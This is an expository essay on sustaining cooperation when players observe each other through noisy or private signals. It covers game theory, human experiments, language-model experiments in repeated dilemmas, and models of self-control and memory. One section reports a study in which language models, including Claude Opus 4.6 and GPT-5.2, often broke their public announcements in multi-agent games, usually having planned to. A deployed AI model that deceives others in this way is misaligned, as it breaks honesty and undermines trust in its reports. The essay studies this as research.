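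Pęski's theorem requires infinitely many signals whose implications vary gradually, with no gaps between them. Play in every round is then an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and an approximate version of the theorem covers large finite sets of signals. More signals usually make more cooperation possible, but with a fixed amount of memory, finer signals bring play closer to one-shot behaviour. Independent signals typically don't meet the theorem's conditions, so Barton's theorem, rather than Pęski's, applies to the two agents with separate tests.

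Simple components could easily run the two-state machine, which needs one bit of memory and a random number. They are less likely to arrive at it by themselves or keep to it, since they would need the right switching probability and no stake in how they use it. A designer who wrote the rules for every component could ignore these problems, but could also just tell the components to cooperate. The machine is useful when the components answer to different people or learn from their own rewards, and there the problems are serious. The strategies behind the general folk theorem are far more complicated, and Pęski doubts that anyone could use such strategies in real interactions.

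Jehiel and Samuelson suggest that components could cooperate because they misunderstand each other. In their model, a player predicts its partner's behaviour from records of earlier games, which list what everyone did but not the signals they saw. To keep the task manageable, the player sorts past situations by whether anyone had already defected, then works out how often players cooperated in each group.

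People cooperated less after a defection, so the player concludes that its own defection would make its partner defect. This is wrong, because the real partner can't see defections and responds only to its own signals. But the mistake gives the player a reason to cooperate, and lets it respond to bad signals once they make it likely enough that its partner has defected. This kind of cooperation doesn't require exact indifference, and some of Jehiel and Samuelson's results hold even when monitoring is far from perfect. An agent that had learned about its partners from logs of past work might make the same mistake.

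### Telling each other what they saw

The agents could avoid much of this difficulty by announcing their verdicts. Announcements are public, so both agents would know when to start a punishment. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for players who communicate this way. But the agents must have a reason to report honestly, and Sugaya notes that no one has clear evidence that a player lied about something only that player saw.

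Bhaskar and van Damme's example of two traders shows how this can fail. Complaining about rotten fruit triggers a punishment that hurts both traders. A trader who receives rotten fruit still believes that the other sent good fruit, so it gains nothing by complaining and stays silent. If a complaint brought compensation instead, the trader would complain even when the fruit was perfect.

The solution is to make each component's payoff independent of its own reports. This is easiest with three or more components. Suppose A tests B's work. If A reports bad work, some of B's payoff moves to C, and A's own payoff is the same whatever it reports. If the work of A and C is tested in a similar way, patient components lose almost nothing, as with transfers based on public signals.

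Two components have no third party to receive the transfer. If B's loss went to A, A would always report a bad verdict, so the loss has to go to no one. Deterring careless work takes a loss of 1.25 in today's payoffs, and honest work fails the test 10% of the time. Each component therefore loses 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 per round and gets 0.875, the same as with the two-state machine. Reporting less often would reduce the waste but would require harsher penalties, which only very patient components could sustain.

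Reports can also be checked against each other when signals are correlated. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied firms whose sales tend to rise and fall together while all of them keep prices high. A secret price cut weakens this correlation. If the firms announce their sales, a firm that has cut its price doesn't know which figure would match its rival's, and mismatched reports expose it. According to Heller, their 2016 paper shows that firms can collude more if they communicate than they could otherwise.

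Heller also argues that the arrangements with communication survive the evolutionary test that belief-free equilibria fail. Players strictly prefer to cooperate and are indifferent only about what they report, so an invading strategy that lies does no better than telling the truth. For independent private signals without communication, Heller leaves open whether any stable arrangement can sustain cooperation. If none can, a cartel whose members are barred from communicating can't last under these conditions.

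### The price of an honest evaluation

The same problem arises in a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the relationship, when an employer judges work that no outsider can assess. Suppose effort costs a worker 1, and the employer privately forms an opinion that is correct 90% of the time. To make effort worthwhile, the worker's pay must be 1.25 higher after a good evaluation than after a bad one. If a bad evaluation saved the employer that money, the employer would give one every time.

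The employer will be honest only if it is equally well off after a good or a bad evaluation. The worker must still get less after a bad one, so the two together get less and some surplus is lost. The employer might give the unpaid bonus to charity, or the two might end a relationship that was valuable to both. In this example, the average waste is again 0.125 per round. Jonathan Levin (2003), Bentley MacLeod (2003) and William Fuchs (2007) analysed contracts built on this principle. Fuchs showed that an employer can waste less by withholding its evaluations for many periods before acting on them, for the same reason that delayed reports help the two agents.

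These contracts also depend on the employer being indifferent between an honest evaluation and a dishonest one. *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2024) shows that earlier arrangements for sustaining effort fail if each side's payoffs are subject to small private shocks. With such shocks, there is no equilibrium in which the worker always exerts effort, but the employer and the worker can sustain some effort if they make simultaneous announcements at the end of each period.

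*Relational contracts with subjective peer evaluations* (Deb, Li and Mukherjee, 2016) studies a firm that pays its workers partly according to what they report about each other. If the workers who evaluate are different from those who exert effort, the firm can avoid the waste and achieve full efficiency, even without repeated interaction. The problem is harder when each worker does both. A team of agents could therefore gain by giving the testing to an agent that writes none of the code, as long as that agent's reward doesn't depend on its verdicts.

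## How do people and language models play when they see each other through noise?

In theory, patient players can cooperate despite noise, but the strategies that achieve this are often delicate, and it isn't obvious that anyone would find them. Economists have looked for these strategies by paying people, mostly students, to play noisy repeated dilemmas. Researchers now have language models play repeated dilemmas too.

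Experimenters can obscure players' choices in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can alter moves, so that a player who chooses to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. They can misreport moves, so that a player cooperates but the partner sees a defection. Or they can withhold or summarise the history. For two agents that test each other's code, an altered move is like a crash that corrupts careful work, a misreport is like a faulty test that fails careful work, and a withheld history is like a missing log. After a crash, both agents can see that the work is bad and its author may know why, but the author may not know that a faulty test has failed its work.

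In the main experiments with people, each game ends after any round with a fixed probability, which stands in for the discount factor δ. A 10% chance of ending corresponds to δ = 0.9. When a game ends, players move on to a new partner, and they play enough games in a session to learn from experience.

### A shared signal that gets noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students at Ohio State University play a prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.9. After each round, both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they had cooperated but included random noise. The number did not depend on which player had defected, much like the price in Green and Porter's cartel. Players learned their payoffs only at the end of a game, so the payoffs gave them no extra information during the game.

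The table scales payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. The middle column gives the highest payoff players could get in an equilibrium that treats them alike and relies only on the shared signal.

| Noise level (β) | Theoretical maximum | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low (1) | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium (4) | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High (10) | 0 | 0.467 |
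| No signal at all | 0 | 0.270 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |

People did worse than the best equilibrium when there was little noise, and better when there was a lot. They did better with high noise because they passed up some chances to gain by cheating, not because they used a bad signal more cleverly. In that condition, they earned about as much as people who met a new partner every round, and people often cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, especially when the payoffs favour cooperation as much as these did.

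The players did respond to incentives, though. Over a session, payoffs rose in the versions of the game where an equilibrium with cooperation existed and fell in the others. By the last game, 85% of players in the versions with such an equilibrium opened by cooperating, compared with 41% in the others.

Payoffs were lowest in the version with no signal, where players kept the same partner but learned nothing about what that partner did. Delayed information may do less harm than no information. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite an earlier experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed about as much to a public good when they saw past contributions late as when they saw them immediately.

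Most players seem to have cooperated whenever the latest number was above some cutoff and defected whenever it was below. They therefore went back to cooperating as soon as the number rose above the cutoff again, unlike a player who follows grim trigger.

### Moves that go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied altered moves with 384 people at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after each round, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Both players saw the resulting move, but only the player whose move was reversed knew about the reversal.

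Two more versions kept the 8-point benefit and varied the error rate. *Lenient* players keep cooperating after a partner's first defection, and *forgiving* players cooperate again after punishing a partner.

| Moves reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
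| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A low error rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, but the higher one reduced it substantially. At either rate, people were much more willing to excuse a first defection than they were without errors, and many explained afterwards that they had assumed it was an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 57% of players in noisy games used lenient strategies, compared with 13% in similar games without noise. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in its replication catalogue, lists one repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

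People often chose strategies other than the ones theorists had favoured. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, does well in evolutionary models. It recovers quickly from accidents, because one mistaken defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both players cooperate again. With the 8-point benefit, it is also an equilibrium. Yet Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anybody used it.

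Many people instead used *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row. This strategy is not an equilibrium in any of the versions, because a partner can exploit it without punishment by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

Noise can make leniency more stable. One lenient strategy switches to permanent defection only after two consecutive rounds in which either player defected. Without errors, a player facing this strategy could defect once and then return to cooperating without being punished. With errors, a single defection is risky because an accidental defection in the next round would trigger permanent punishment. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium when one move in eight goes wrong and the benefit of cooperation is 8 points, although it would not be one if moves never went wrong.

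Theory correctly predicted where cooperation would be weakest. When the benefit was only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. With larger benefits and the same error rate, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. Even with the largest benefit, an estimated 23% of players always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cooperative strategies earned more in the versions with larger benefits, which suggests that many people had not yet learned how best to respond to the others.

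### Reports that only one player sees

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same game. They recruited 206 people at New York University and used a δ of 0.9. Under public and private monitoring, each report of a move was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both reports when monitoring was public, but each saw only the report about their partner when it was private.

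The report also determined the payoff. A player who cooperated got 46 points after a good report and 8 after a bad one, whatever the partner had done. A false report therefore hurt the person who saw it, just as a reversed move hurts the partner in the Harvard experiment. But under private monitoring, the partner did not find out until the game was over.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
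| Cooperation, first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Kept cooperating after a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Returned to cooperation after a good report | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The cooperation rates come from the last four games of each session. People cooperated as much under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. People under private monitoring were less likely to cooperate in the first round than those under public monitoring, but the difference over all rounds was not statistically significant. They also coordinated well, with both players making the same move in 66% of rounds, compared with 72% under perfect monitoring.

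This is better than one might expect from the argument that players should ignore a private bad signal, which assumes that the partner was almost certainly cooperating. In the laboratory, 39% of players opened by defecting, so a bad report in the first round was right about 85% of the time. Bhaskar and van Damme's principle that cooperation requires defection applied without anyone having to randomise, because enough partners already defected to make bad reports believable.

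People cooperated much less than theory allows. A player who defects alone gains only 0.36 on the scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1. Because this temptation is so small, the two-state machine that keeps its partner indifferent would sustain cooperation in about 95% of rounds and defect after only about 5% of bad reports. People who had been cooperating defected after roughly half of bad reports, and an estimated 27% of players always defected. Noise can't explain most of the shortfall, since people cooperated only 46% of the time even under perfect monitoring, where full cooperation is an equilibrium.

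Machines that keep a partner indifferent have to respond more strongly to reports when they are noisier, but people responded less strongly, as in the experiments by Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama. Getting a good report instead of a bad one raised the chance of cooperation by 35 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public monitoring and 30 under private monitoring. Players in the 2009 experiment also became more tolerant as noise increased, lowering the cutoff below which they punished.

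Under private monitoring, the most popular cooperative strategy uses a running score that starts at zero, rises by one after each good report and falls by one after each bad one, within limits of 2 and −2. The player cooperates as long as the score is not negative. A bad report in the first round therefore makes the player defect immediately, but once the score reaches 2, the player keeps cooperating even after two bad reports in a row. About 20% of players seem to have used this rule, which needs only four memory states. Another 10% waited for three consecutive bad reports and then defected permanently.

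In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage that noise does to efficiency. The size of that damage varies between experiments. In the Harvard experiment, noise that reversed one move in sixteen did not significantly lower cooperation. In the New York experiment, cooperation was higher with noisy public reports than with perfect information. In the Ohio experiment, even low noise reduced payoffs. One possible reason is that the Ohio players saw a single number that could not identify a defector, whereas the others saw a separate move or report for each player. But the payoffs and the form of the noise also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

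Keeping the same partner seems to matter more for cooperation than seeing that partner's moves accurately. Aoyagi and colleagues describe experiments by Duffy and Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 played a different member of their group each round. Each player saw their current partner's move perfectly but not what happened in other pairs. In theory, the threat of retaliation spreading through the group after one defection could have sustained cooperation, but people failed to sustain it.

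Firms with a lot at stake tend not to rely on private signals. Harrington and Skrzypacz, whom Aoyagi and colleagues also cite, found that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to share their sales figures. They also transferred profits through sales between members.

### Language models that see every move

As a baseline without noise, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt included every earlier move and the total number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

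| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first two models reciprocated cooperation and almost never cooperated straight after a defection. They look much less lenient than people, who continued to cooperate after about 40% of first defections even when they saw moves perfectly. But the comparison is rough because the figures for models combine all rounds and opponents, including opponents that always defect, so many of the defections in the last column were predictable. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence on the response to a single defection. It reports that Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 switched to permanent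 defection after one bad experience.

Such habits would reduce cooperation if reports were sometimes wrong. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 started by cooperating and responded to each report exactly as that model responded to real moves, they would cooperate in about 76% of choices over ten rounds with accurate reports, and in about 63% with one report in ten wrong. This projection assumes that models would not adapt to noise. People became more lenient when they knew that moves or reports could be wrong, and a model might too if its prompt explained this. Affonso did not vary the noise, so the experiment can't show whether models forgive a single bad signal, retaliate or ignore it.

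The "noise" reported in a study of language models may not apply to the games the models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and saw the full, correct history. The study used a 5% error rate only in artificial games that trained a separate program to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat.

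Gao and Raffo (2026) come closer to withholding a history in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. They had five small open models play 100 rounds, with no false reports or altered moves. In one version, two players with memories kept the same partner throughout. In the other, one player was told that its partner would change and was given no history of that partner, and the partner had no memory either.

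| | Fixed partner, full history | Changing partner, no partner history |
|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier study | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated much less when partners changed. The models mostly cooperated about as much as before or more, which suggests that their cooperation did not depend on the prospect of retaliation. This evidence is weak, because the version with changing partners also changed the available history, and the models are small and dated. The results can't show how a capable model would use a partial log or a summary written by another agent.

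### Habits that ignore the partner

Larger models can also be insensitive to what their partners do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B in a six-player, ten-round game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 per round to a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability the players know. Players see all contributions after each round, so again there is no noise.

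The group does best to contribute nothing if that probability is below one half, and exactly 20 units each if it is above. Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan paid more, but their contributions hardly changed. When scripted partners never contributed, which put the target out of reach, every model still contributed something, although contributing nothing was best.

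Copies of these models often reach the target together, so they would probably pass a simple test of cooperation. But the threat of retaliation can't deter an agent that hardly responds to its partners, and its partners have no reason to fear retaliation from it. The group would then be cooperating without the deterrence that the theory of repeated games describes, and better or worse monitoring would make little difference.

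The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account", described the loss as a disaster and named the type of game. Replacing these phrases with neutral ones did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but adding that the player cared only about its own cash reduced them for most models. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. In the 2025 experiments by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes changed the strategies that models appeared to use as much as switching models did.

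Models may also recognise the textbook game. Affonso labelled the options with random letters, but GPT-5 Nano still justified defecting as the "dominant strategy". Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, which was the last. Its written reasoning shifted at the same point from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not apply the standard argument for defecting in the last round.

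These games are a poor test of the theory because players know which round is the last, and self-interested players who expect each other to be self-interested should then never cooperate. When models cooperate anyway, the threat of later punishment can't be the whole explanation. Games that end at random would better show whether models are responding to incentives or cooperating out of habit.

Results also change from one model generation to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Some of these differences may come from the opponents, because Affonso tested the most capable models only against scripted strategies and the cheaper ones against each other as well.

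### One agent built from several models

The models that make up a single agent might be able to coordinate by announcing their plans. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards, every model saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs.

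No model was consistently honest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort by any player, but broke 62% of its announcements in a game where one player has to volunteer to give up some of its reward. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. In the games where models broke their word most often, they had usually planned to do so.

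Models sometimes broke their announcements by cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama models broke 98% of their announcements by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. They earned almost the full cooperative payoff of 3 each. GPT groups ended up ordering expensive meals and earned 2.

Mixed groups had a further problem because some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as non-binding. This left some models better off than others from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds even though every model could see what the others had done. A public record therefore does not guarantee that players will agree on what it means. Strategies for private monitoring that depend on honest reports would face the same difficulty, although the announcements here were about future actions rather than what a model had observed.

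One careless member can also undo the others' cooperation. In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues found that groups in which everyone contributed exactly a fair share often failed because a single agent stopped contributing in the last round. Groups that contributed more than necessary could absorb the shortfall. Their extra contributions, like the extra effort in Radner and colleagues' partnership, made failure rarer but caused some waste.

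Replacing one model with a newer version may change how the whole group behaves. GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6% of cases. Rewards and punishments tuned to the first model would probably fail with the second.

These experiments are less informative about agents whose parts share a goal, because the games assign each model its own payoff, whereas a builder can often give all the models the same task and the same measure of success. When models serve different people or learn from separate rewards, a team could use the New York experiment as a template. The models would play games that end at random, with one report in ten wrong, and the team would compare play under a log that every model can read with play under private logs. The models' responses to a single bad report would show whether they are as lenient as people.

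## What can a person's later selves learn about the earlier ones?

Unlike the players in these experiments, a person's successive selves can't respond to a defection in the next round, because each acts only once. A later self learns about an earlier one from memory or from records such as the dieter's notebook. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that willpower is nevertheless a kind of bargain among these selves, and economists have later worked out what the selves must remember for the bargain to hold.

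### Why the selves disagree

Standard economics assumes exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, reviews experiments in which people and animals instead discount hyperbolically:

value now = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the reward's value if received immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. The discounted value falls steeply over the first days of delay and then levels off.

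Suppose *k* is 1 per day. A student can drink on Saturday night, which is worth 35, or stay sober and do better on a test on Tuesday, which is worth 100. On Thursday, drinking is worth 35/3, or 11.7, and the test 100/6, or 16.7, so the student plans to stay sober. At the party, drinking is worth 35 and the test only 100/4, or 25. The preference switches about fifteen hours before the party, though the student has learned nothing in the meantime. An exponential discounter would never switch, because each passing day multiplies both values by the same number.

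The same curve also gives the student a reason to resist. If the party and the test come round every week, the student can compare drinking every Saturday with never drinking. At the first party, the totals are:

| Saturdays counted | Always drink | Always stay sober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 39.4 | 34.1 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 43.6 |

Drinking tonight is tempting because it is so close. Later parties are further away, so each one adds more to the total value of staying sober than to the total value of drinking. With four Saturdays at stake, staying sober is slightly better even for the student with a glass in hand. Counting more Saturdays would not change an exponential discounter's choice, since each week's pair of values would be a scaled-down copy of the first.

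### Each choice as a test case

The student would do better still by drinking tonight and staying sober on the other three Saturdays. Tonight's self therefore faces these payoffs:

| | Later selves stay sober | Later selves drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Drink tonight** | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| **Stay sober tonight** | 43.6 | 33.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Drinking tonight gains 10 whatever the later selves do, yet the student prefers staying sober throughout to drinking throughout. Ainslie proposes that people escape the dilemma by treating the present choice as a test case for later ones. If the student expects to act next week as they act tonight, the choice is between staying sober throughout, worth 43.6, and drinking throughout, worth 43.3.

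An imperfect link between tonight's choice and later ones can justify staying sober if enough is at stake. With four Saturdays, staying sober tonight is worthwhile only if it makes later sobriety almost certain and drinking makes it almost impossible. Staying sober is worthwhile over a year of Saturdays even if it makes the later selves only about 30 percentage points more likely to do the same.

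Whether a choice serves as a test case depends on which other choices the person regards as similar. Ainslie (2015) discusses a story by the economist Richard Thaler about winning $300 in a football lottery and wanting to spend it on a celebration rather than invest it. Spending a rare windfall sets no precedent for spending one's salary, so later selves learn little from it.

In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso imagine an angel telling a smoker who is trying to quit that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that the smoker will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Resisting makes sense only if the future is still open, and Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that today's cigarette matters as a precedent.

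The conclusion goes a little too far, because the angel's promise also rules out every other way one cigarette could lead to more. *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) models a person for whom giving in makes the next temptation stronger. This person may also resist when the choice will recur, without drawing any conclusions about their own character. Or they may procrastinate, giving in today because they expect to resist later anyway.

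### How can a later self punish an earlier one?

Ainslie and Monterosso accept that next Saturday's self can't retaliate against tonight's, and say the terms of the prisoner's dilemma need a slight change.

Ainslie replies that a later self can withdraw the cooperation the earlier one was counting on. Tonight's self already cares about next month's tests. If it drinks, next week's self may lose confidence that the plan will succeed, see no point in a sacrifice that later selves will waste, and drink too. Next week's self does this for its own benefit, but tonight's self loses as much as it would from deliberate revenge. The threat is also credible, since a self that expects the others to drink does best to drink.

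But the student can call off the threat on Sunday morning by resolving to start again, as the dieter could after a high reading. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) raises this problem for models in which a person knows their own preferences perfectly and the selves rely on threats. Such models also have infinitely many equilibria.

The punishment for a lapse can be a change in what the person believes about themselves. If a lapse shows a student that their willpower is weak, a new resolution can't undo the discovery. But the student might forget the lapse, so the strength of the deterrent depends on memory.

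### Remembering the act but not the craving

People's actions are evidence of their willpower only if they remember the actions better than the feelings behind them. Someone who could recall exactly how strong last week's craving was, and how well they could bear it, would not need to infer their willpower from what they did. And if people forgot what they did, a lapse would not change what they later believed about their willpower.

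Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, argue that people generally remember what they did more reliably than what they felt. In one set of experiments they cite, people's later judgements of a painful medical procedure differed systematically from the ratings they gave moment by moment during it. Asking oneself whether one smoked a cigarette yesterday is therefore more informative than asking how much one craved it. Actions also leave traces, such as an empty packet, and are harder to misremember in a flattering way.

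In the terms of repeated games, a person's later selves monitor the earlier ones through memory. An earlier self can't observe a later one, so it has to predict what the later self will remember and do.

### A driver who forgets the last exit

Imperfect memory can cause trouble even if all the selves want the same thing. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver heading home on a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember passing the first.

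The driver must therefore follow the same rule at both exits. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so without randomizing the best plan is to continue. But a driver who follows this plan and sees an exit will think it is equally likely to be either one. Leaving now appears to be worth 2, half of 4, which is better than the 1 from continuing to the motel. The driver wants to abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened and their preferences have not changed.

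Choosing at random raises the average payoff, but the problem remains. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the average payoff is *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit.

Someone who follows that plan reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so on seeing an exit, they should put the chance that it is the first at 60%. If they hold that 60% fixed and choose a new rule for this exit and any later one, leaving with probability 2/3 looks best, because it appears to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. A driver who reasons this way would want to revise every rule except leaving with probability 5/9, which gives only 1.19 on average.

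Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe this approach as one in which the driver at an exit controls only what happens there and takes behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose the driver would leave the other exit with probability 1/3. There is a 0.4 chance that this is the second exit, where leaving is worth 4, so leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also comes to 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the best plan.

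Piccione and Rubinstein discuss both ways of reasoning in their original paper, and find each plausible but neither valid in every case. The disagreement is about whether a self that changes its mind should assume that its other selves will change theirs too. Ainslie's test cases raise a similar question, but the student's later selves may remember Saturday night, whereas the driver at the second exit has no trace of what happened at the first and so can't use the earlier choice as evidence.

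The driver's two selves also want the same thing but hold different information, which makes theirs a *team problem*. Rewards and punishments would not help them. With one bit of memory, such as a knot tied in a handkerchief at the first exit, the driver would always get home, and the average payoff would rise from 1.33 to 4.

### What a remembered lapse costs

Bénabou and Tirole's 2004 model combines a conflict of interest with imperfect memory. On each of two days, a person decides in the morning whether to attempt something that needs willpower, such as a day without smoking. A craving comes in the afternoon, and the person either holds out or gives in. A strong-willed person can bear the craving, while a weak-willed person would rather give in. The person learns which type they are by feeling the craving, but by the next morning they can no longer recall how it felt.

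The person can still remember what they did. They remember a lapse with probability λ and never remember one that didn't happen.

Some made-up payoffs show how this works. Not trying is worth 10, trying and then giving in is worth 14, and holding out is worth 24 after subtracting the discomfort. In the morning, however, the prospect of immediate pleasure makes not trying feel like 20. Someone who believes they are strong-willed with probability *r* will try only if

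24*r* + 14(1 − *r*) ≥ 20,

which requires *r* to be at least 0.6. Seen from the day before, trying is better for both types, since even a failed attempt is worth more than none. Today's self therefore wants tomorrow's self to be confident.

This gives a weak-willed person a reason to hold out on the first afternoon. Suppose giving in then feels better than holding out by 1. Strong-willed people never give in, so a person who remembers a lapse knows they are weak-willed and will not try the next day. They remember a lapse with probability λ and then lose up to 14 − 10, or 4, so they will consider holding out only if 4λ is more than 1. If they forget more than three quarters of their lapses, the fear of losing confidence can't keep them from giving in.

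Memory also determines how confident the person must be to begin with. Suppose that every weak-willed person gives in on the first day. Someone who remembers no lapse the next morning is either strong-willed, or weak-willed and forgetful. If their confidence was ρ at the start, it is now

ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − λ)).

This reaches *r* when ρ = (1 − λ)*r*/(1 − λ*r*). If the person starts with less confidence than that, they won't try again even with a clean memory, so a weak-willed person has nothing to protect by holding out. The table gives this minimum for *r* = 0.6 and shows what happens to people who start with a confidence of 0.5.

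| Chance of remembering a lapse (λ) | Minimum confidence | Weak-willed person holds out on day 1 | Person tries on day 2 if no lapse comes to mind | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | does not try | does not try | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 33% | 50% | 34.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 63% | 28% | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 67% | 25% | 34.4 |

The 0.60 in the first row is only the formula's limit, because weak-willed people never hold out if they forget every lapse. The minimum also applies only after an attempt has begun. With these payoffs and a λ of 0.9, someone whose confidence was below about 0.31 would not try on the first morning unless having no cigarettes in the house forced them to.

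The third and fourth columns depend on each other. If weak-willed people always held out, a clean memory would be no evidence of strength, and nobody with a confidence of 0.5 would try again. If they never held out, a clean memory would be good enough evidence to make holding out worthwhile. In equilibrium, weak-willed people hold out just often enough that someone with a clean memory has a confidence of 0.6 and is indifferent about trying again.

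As a result, strong-willed people suffer for lapses they never committed. With a λ of 0.5, someone who held out on the first day gives up without trying on the second day half the time, because remembering no lapse might mean that they lapsed and forgot. This resembles the price wars that honest firms start when demand is weak. People who start with confidence above 0.6 avoid the loss. If they remember enough of their lapses, even the weak-willed ones hold out on the first day, and all of them try again on the second.

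Better memory makes weak-willed people hold out more often on the first day. But it also makes the threat of a remembered lapse more effective, so a smaller chance of trying again is enough to motivate them. In this example the second effect is slightly larger, and the average payoff falls as λ rises from 0.5 to 1. Bénabou and Tirole show that perfect memory of lapses is always better than none, but note that when confidence is low, more memory may not always be better between these extremes.

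### Diaries and strict parents

People can improve their memory of lapses by keeping records. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's observation that therapists' patients often behave less impulsively when they write down what they do. They also cite Dilip Soman's finding that shoppers remember their spending better when they write cheques than when they use credit cards.

A diary can reveal lapses even if people never record the ones they would rather forget. In Bénabou and Tirole's extension of the model, a person makes an entry after holding out and leaves the page blank after giving in, so the next morning's self takes a blank page as a sign of a lapse. This works if an honest entry takes little effort to write and a convincing false one takes enough to deter lying. Other reminders of a lapse, such as a full ashtray, also help because they would expose a false entry.

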